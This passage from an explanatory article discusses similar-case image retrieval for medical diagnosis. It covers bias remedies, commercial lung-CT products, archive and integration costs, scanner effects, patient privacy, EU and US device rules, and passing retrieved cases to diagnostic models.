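One proposed remedy is for doctors to commit to a diagnosis before they search. This has some indirect support, since physicians who saw an AI's diagnosis first were generally more likely to defer to it. But the orthopaedists in the spine study committed first, and they kept most of their wrong answers as well as nearly all their correct ones. Committing first may therefore make doctors less likely to correct their mistakes, although the display in that study also favoured the first answer.

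A more demanding version asks doctors to reflect on the findings before they settle on a diagnosis. This helped the Rotterdam residents, but other results are less encouraging. *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018) compared short and long forms of guided reflection with first impressions in 186 students, and neither form improved accuracy. *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* cites an experiment on dengue fever in which reflection did not always correct errors caused by recent cases. Reflection also takes time, and two physicians quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010) argued that doctors must use it selectively and that nobody had shown how to recognise when it is necessary.

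Software could instead show the nearest case of every plausible diagnosis. The best evidence for such comparisons comes from training without images. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, gave 91 Brazilian medical residents a two-hour exercise on written cases of either jaundice or chronic diarrhoea. For each case, the residents listed the findings for and against every candidate diagnosis, and the expected findings that were absent. They then marked the findings that distinguished the diseases and compared their answers with experts' answers.

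A week later, the residents saw a case of hepatitis or inflammatory bowel disease, followed by look-alike cases of other diseases. Those who had practised on the relevant group of diseases scored 0.40 out of 1 on the look-alikes, compared with 0.24 for the others. Practice made no significant difference when no misleading case came first. The benefit seems to have come from knowing which findings separate similar diseases, which a doctor may not learn from pictures alone.

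In the 2020 dermatology experiment, showing images from every category did not improve accuracy, which is a reason for caution about displays of this kind. However, the experiment measured average accuracy, not how often raters were misled by a look-alike. A display might do better if it showed only two or three serious candidates and pointed out the features that distinguish them, as the Brazilian exercise did.

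Rumberger and colleagues suggest, but did not test, displaying a confidence score beside each retrieved case or a heat map of the areas that made the images similar. A raw distance would mean little to most doctors, but developers could convert it into, for example, how often matches at that distance had the right diagnosis in earlier tests. Even then, a look-alike with another disease can be very close to the query and so receive a good score.

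The software could use the same scores to return nothing when no case is close enough, but this could also hide many correct cases. With the best network in the salivary gland tool from Munich, a correct case scored higher than an incorrect one about 75% of the time. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that hides 80% of the incorrect cases would also hide about 46% of the correct ones.

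A single cut-off would probably hide rare diseases most often, because an archive with few examples of a disease is less likely to contain a close match. Developers could set a separate cut-off for each disease, but they would need enough confirmed cases to test each one. As a compromise, they could put distant matches behind a warning, so that the doctor can still look at them without mistaking the first result for a good match.

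## Why are these tools still rare in clinics?

Doctors seldom use similar-case search, although several companies sell it, mostly for lung CT. The main obstacle is the image archive, which is expensive to build, hard to share between hospitals and tied to the scanners its images came from. Retrieval also competes with automatic diagnosis, which gives doctors an answer they can read faster than a set of cases.

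### Products on the market

Fujifilm began selling a search tool for lung cancer CT in October 2012, according to *Development and Commercialization of "SYNAPSE Case Match" Content-based Image Retrieval System* (Oosawa, Hisanaga and colleagues, 2014). Japan's device regulator, the PMDA, publishes the official product information for two approved tools, one from Fujifilm (*類似画像症例検索ソフトウェア FS-CM687 型*, 2025) and one from Fujitsu (*HOPE LifeMark-類似画像症例検索支援システム for びまん性肺疾患*, 2025). Spada and colleagues were therefore mistaken when they wrote in May 2026 that clinical radiology had no commercial retrieval system, only a few academic prototypes.

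According to contextflow (2021), the company received a certificate in June 2021 that allowed it to sell medical devices in the EU. beudamed's *contextflow SERACH Lung CT* lists the company's lung tool as a content-based image retrieval application on the market in Austria, Germany and the Netherlands.

The other large supplier is Siemens. Siemens Healthineers' 2021 brochure *syngo.via Similar Patient Search VA20A* offers a 90-day free trial of the tool tested in Erlangen and Essen. It states that the tool is not available in all countries and that Siemens cannot guarantee its future availability.

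| Product | What it searches | Who supplies the archive | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| contextflow ADVANCE Chest CT | Lung CT | The company | EU medical device, on the company's website in July 2026 |
| Siemens Similar Patient Search | CT of interstitial lung disease | The company, through the cloud | Offered in some countries in 2021 |
| Fujifilm FS-CM687 | Lung nodules, liver masses, diffuse lung disease | The hospital | Approved in Japan |
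| Fujitsu HOPE LifeMark | CT of diffuse lung disease | The hospital | Approved in Japan |
| MetaOptima DermEngine Visual Search | Skin images | The company, with images from dermatologists | Offered in 2018 |

The source for the dermatology entry is DermEngine's *How Is Intelligent Dermatology Software Supporting Your Practice?* (2018), which recommends the tool for consultations and teaching but gives no regulatory status. Coreline Soft, whose software the Seoul researchers used, describes retrieval in *CBIR aids ILD diagnosis accuracy and consistency* as research it took part in, not as a product it sells. In pathology, Spada and colleagues found no search tool in widespread diagnostic use.

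### From search engine to extra feature

Many radiologists already use AI for other tasks. Spada and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 48% of European radiologists said they used it, mostly for detection, classification and reporting.

contextflow has moved in the same direction. In October 2022 it renamed its product, explaining in contextflow's *Out with the old, ADVANCEing towards the new!* (2022) that "SEARCH" no longer covered everything the software did. The newer version is on the market in 16 countries, and beudamed's *contextflow ADVANCE Chest CT* classes it as computer-aided detection. Search is now one function beside measuring lung damage and tracking nodules. On the product page, contextflow's *ADVANCE Chest CT CE Mark*, doctors praise the software for measuring disease, comparing follow-up scans and recognising patterns. None of them mentions looking at a retrieved case.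 These are advertisements, but they suggest what the company thinks hospitals will pay for.

One likely reason is that a hospital would use a search licence much less often than a detection licence. Detection software can check every chest CT automatically, while a radiologist starts a search only when a scan is puzzling. About 20% of cases need extra research, by contextflow's own estimate.

In June 2026, the Australian company 4DMedical agreed to buy contextflow, which 4DMedical (2026) describes as a leader in lung cancer detection and workflow software. *Warum eine Wiener Suchmaschine für Röntgenbilder nach Australien verkauft wurde* (Dax, 2026) gives the price as about €11.4 million in cash, plus up to €6.5 million in shares if contextflow meets certain targets. Contextflow's founder, Markus Holzer, told Dax that the company needed another funding round to expand and that investment had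 been hard to raise. The company had this difficulty despite a 2024 contract with a German health insurer, the first in Europe to reimburse AI in radiology.

### The cost of confirmed cases

A retrieval tool needs its images for as long as anyone uses it, whereas a company can sell a detection model without the training images. Each image in a retrieval tool also needs a diagnosis that a doctor can trust.

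Haubold and colleagues describe an archive for the Siemens tool with 13,658 marked regions from 621 patients, covering 69 lung diseases. It averages 22 regions per patient but only nine patients per disease, which is too few to show every form a disease can take. If a specialist needed one minute to mark each region, marking them all would take about 228 hours. Confirming the diagnoses takes longer, because someone has to find the tissue result or follow the patient's later course.

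Rare diseases slow the work further. A hospital that sees a disease twice a year needs five years to collect ten patients, and some will never have a confirmed diagnosis. Ready-made collections often don't help, because, as Khun Jush and colleagues note, the large datasets from studies and hospitals are often anonymised and have no annotations. Once a hospital has removed the patient's identity, it may be impossible to look up what the biopsy later showed.

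The two Japanese products avoid the cost of a central archive by having each hospital build its own. Fujitsu's software automatically analyses and stores suitable CTs as they reach the hospital's image store, and Fujifilm (2025) describes a prototype that also registers cases automatically. Automatic registration saves labour but doesn't confirm diagnoses. Small hospitals without a lung specialist also need a good archive most, but will have few proven cases of rare lung diseases to put in one.

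### Connecting to the hospital's image store

DICOM, the standard that hospital image stores use to exchange scans, was not designed for searching by appearance. As Valente and colleagues explained in 2013, DICOM searches only match text in a limited number of fields, and many stores index little more than the patient's name, the type of scan and identification numbers. A retrieval tool therefore has to keep its own index and fetch the images from the store.

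*Deep Learning for Content-Based Medical Image Retrieval* (2026) describes a retrieval system for brain tumours, built with 15,873 MRI slices from 658 patients at Taipei Veterans General Hospital. The radiologist selects a slice in a web viewer, which sends the search software the ID numbers of the examination, series and image. The software fetches the slice from the image store, computes its embedding and returns the ten slices with the closest embeddings. When the radiologist picks one, the viewer loads that patient's whole series, because a single slice may not show the tumour.

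A search took 0.3 seconds on average with one user, 3.2 seconds with 16 and 25.7 seconds with 128. With 256 users, every search exceeded the browser's 30-second limit. These times fit a system that completes about five searches a second on a computer with one ordinary graphics card. Fifty radiologists who each searched once a minute would need less than one search a second, so such delays matter less than the researchers suggest when they call them a critical limitation.

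The connection may be harder to reproduce elsewhere. The Taipei team used an open-source viewer and an open-source image server, but most hospitals would have to connect the search to a commercial system. contextflow lists integrations with Agfa, Medigration, Philips and Sectra. A hospital with another supplier would probably need a new integration.

### Scanners and stains

Scanners differ in the noise and sharpness of their images, and these differences affect the embedding, the list of numbers that the search compares. Suppose a query scan and a stored scan show the same disease but come from different scanners. Their embeddings might differ by 1 in the numbers that reflect disease and by 3 in those that reflect the scanner, for a Euclidean distance of √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2. A stored scan of another disease from the same scanner as the query might differ by 2 in the disease numbers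 and by 0 in the scanner numbers, for a distance of 2, so the search would rank the wrong disease first.

Makers deal with this by limiting the scans their tools can be used on, according to the Japanese product information. Fujitsu's tool accepts only scans from Canon and GE machines, taken without contrast, with slices no thicker than 3.75 millimetres. It also excludes scans that show a malignant tumour or fluid around the lungs, though patients with diffuse lung disease can have either. Fujifilm has tested its tool only within certain noise limits, and hospitals must check that their scans meet these limits before using the tool. Noise is measured as the standard deviation of the brightness of air, which should look uniform. It must be between 66 and 96 for lung nodules and between 5 and 15 for liver masses.

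The Taipei researchers used scans from 2000 to 2017, mainly from 1.5-tesla machines. They have not yet tested the search on scans from the stronger 3-tesla machines that hospitals increasingly use for brain tumours.

Pathology has a similar problem with stains. Laboratories cut tissue to different thicknesses and use different dye recipes, so the same tumour can look pinker in one hospital and more purple in another. An engine such as Yottixel, which groups patches by colour before choosing among them, may then select different parts of two similar slides. Developers can adjust the colours to a common standard or train the network on slides from many laboratories, but a hospital still has to check the results on its own slides.

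### Real patients in the results

Unlike a classifier, a retrieval tool displays other patients' images. Spada and colleagues warn that a rare finding or unusual anatomy can identify a patient even after the hospital has removed the name.

The details that make a retrieved case useful to a doctor, such as age, history and outcome, also help identify the patient. For example, a disease that affects one person in 100,000 will have about ten patients in a region of a million people. If half are women and a fifth of those are in their forties, a result labelled "woman, 40–49" may describe only one person. A colleague or neighbour who knows about her illness could then learn whatever else the case contains.

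Spada and colleagues would like future tools to search for patients whose disease developed in a similar way over several scans. Such searches would make patients even easier to identify. Hospitals often delete scan dates to protect patients' privacy, but this also removes the record of how fast the disease progressed. Replacing the dates with the intervals between scans is a partial solution.

Hospitals can also train a network together without exchanging images, by sharing only the changes each makes to it. This method, called federated learning, does not guarantee privacy, because attackers may be able to reconstruct images from those changes. It also helps only with training, since a doctor in one hospital still cannot look at a case that another hospital will not release.

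### How device rules treat a list of cases

US and EU legal texts are clearer about whether a retrieval tool is a medical device than Spada and colleagues suggest. They consider the regulatory status of retrieval unclear because the rules mainly address tools with a yes-or-no output.

In the EU, Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation covers software that provides information used for diagnostic or treatment decisions, even if the software doesn't state a diagnosis. Such software is in class IIa by default, class IIb if the decisions could cause serious harm, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent certifier has to assess the manufacturer for all three classes. The contextflow tool is in class IIa. A search tool for suspected melanoma might belong in a higher class, because missing a melanoma can be fatal.

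Section 520(o) of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some decision-support software for doctors from device regulation. Image search for diagnosis does not qualify, because exempt software must not process or analyse a medical image. A display of similar cases might still meet another of the conditions, that doctors can independently review the basis for a recommendation. The maker of an image search tool for diagnosis would normally have to show the Food and Drug Administration that it is equivalent to a device already on the market, or use a separate route for new kinds of device. A tool intended purely for teaching generally falls outside these rules.

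It remains unclear what the maker should have to prove. For Fujifilm's tool, PMDA lists a test with 30 cases for each type of disease. A search for a lung nodule or liver mass passed if at least three of the ten results looked similar or somewhat similar. For diffuse lung disease, one was enough. The tool met the standard if 70% of searches passed, so for diffuse lung disease it needed only 21 searches that each returned one somewhat similar result. Fujitsu's tool was tested on 24 images, with three lung specialists judging the results. Its pass rate was 87.5%, and the criterion was also one similar result out of ten (PMDA).

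These tests measured resemblance, not whether the cases had the same disease or whether doctors made better diagnoses. The instructions accordingly restrict both tools to specialists or doctors working under their guidance, except when Fujifilm's is used for teaching, and neither tool is meant to establish a diagnosis by itself. Fujifilm's tool returns nothing if the archive has no visually similar case, a safeguard that many research systems lack. But the hospital is responsible for the cases in the archive, so approval of the software does not guarantee that the archived diagnoses are right.

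### Does better automatic diagnosis remove the need?

Few doctors would want to compare cases if software named the right disease almost every time, and it may already be close to doing so for common diseases. The Taipei team used one network for both classification and search, with seven categories: five kinds of tumour, slices from tumour patients that showed no tumour, and normal brains. The classifier had an average F1 score of 95.0%, and 94.1% of the first ten search results were in the right category. When the retrieved cases nearly always have the same label as the classifier's answer, they add little to it.

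This comparison covers single slices from one hospital and only five types of tumour. For a sixth type, search would have the same advantage as in the 2018 dermatology study, as long as the archive held some examples of it.

General-purpose models can name diseases outside a fixed list, but they did badly on the unusual skin cases in the DermCase tests. Newer models may do better, and the tests did not show whether a doctor with similar cases would have outperformed the models tested. The radiology reader studies do not answer that question either, because none compared retrieval with a strong automatic diagnosis. The one large direct comparison, in dermatology, found that a classifier's probabilities helped and similar images did not.

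### Giving the cases to a model

Retrieval software can also pass similar cases to a model instead of showing them to the doctor, and the model uses them to produce a diagnosis. DermAgent does this with skin cases. The model can compare dozens of cases in the time a doctor needs for one, and developers can add a new disease to the archive without retraining the model. Patients are also less likely to be recognised if nobody sees the retrieved images.

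A simple version of the method averages two probabilities:

p = λ · p_cases + (1 − λ) · p_model

Here p_cases is the share of retrieved cases with a disease, p_model is the model's own estimate and λ is the weight given to the cases. Suppose the model's estimate for melanoma is 30%, 12 of 16 retrieved cases are melanomas and λ is 0.5. The combined estimate is 0.5 × 75% + 0.5 × 30%, or about 53%. But if half the archived cases are melanomas and only 5% of the clinic's lesions are, the 12 cases correspond to a probability of about 14%, by the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, and the combined estimate would be 22%.

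A doctor who sees only "53%" cannot notice the error. A language model that reads the cases as part of its input is even harder to check, because it has no fixed λ to inspect. It might copy the most common label or ignore the cases. The maker would also be selling a diagnosis instead of a list of references, so a test of visual resemblance like the Japanese ones would no longer be enough.

The best argument for showing doctors the retrieved cases is that they can reject a match using information the model may not have, such as how the patient's illness began or what an earlier scan looked like. But comparing cases takes time, and there is little experimental evidence so far that it helps doctors catch a wrong AI diagnosis.

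A compromise would be to show the similar cases only when most of them contradict the model's diagnosis. Its value depends on how independent the search is of the model. Suppose the model is right in 80 of 100 cases and the search shares its network. At the invented agreement rates used earlier, the search would contradict four of the 80 right diagnoses and three of the 20 wrong ones. The doctor would have only seven sets of cases to examine, but would get no warning about the other 17 errors. A search as independent as the colleague in that example would contradict 16 right diagnoses and 16 wrong ones, so the doctor would have 32 sets to examine and only four errors would go unflagged.
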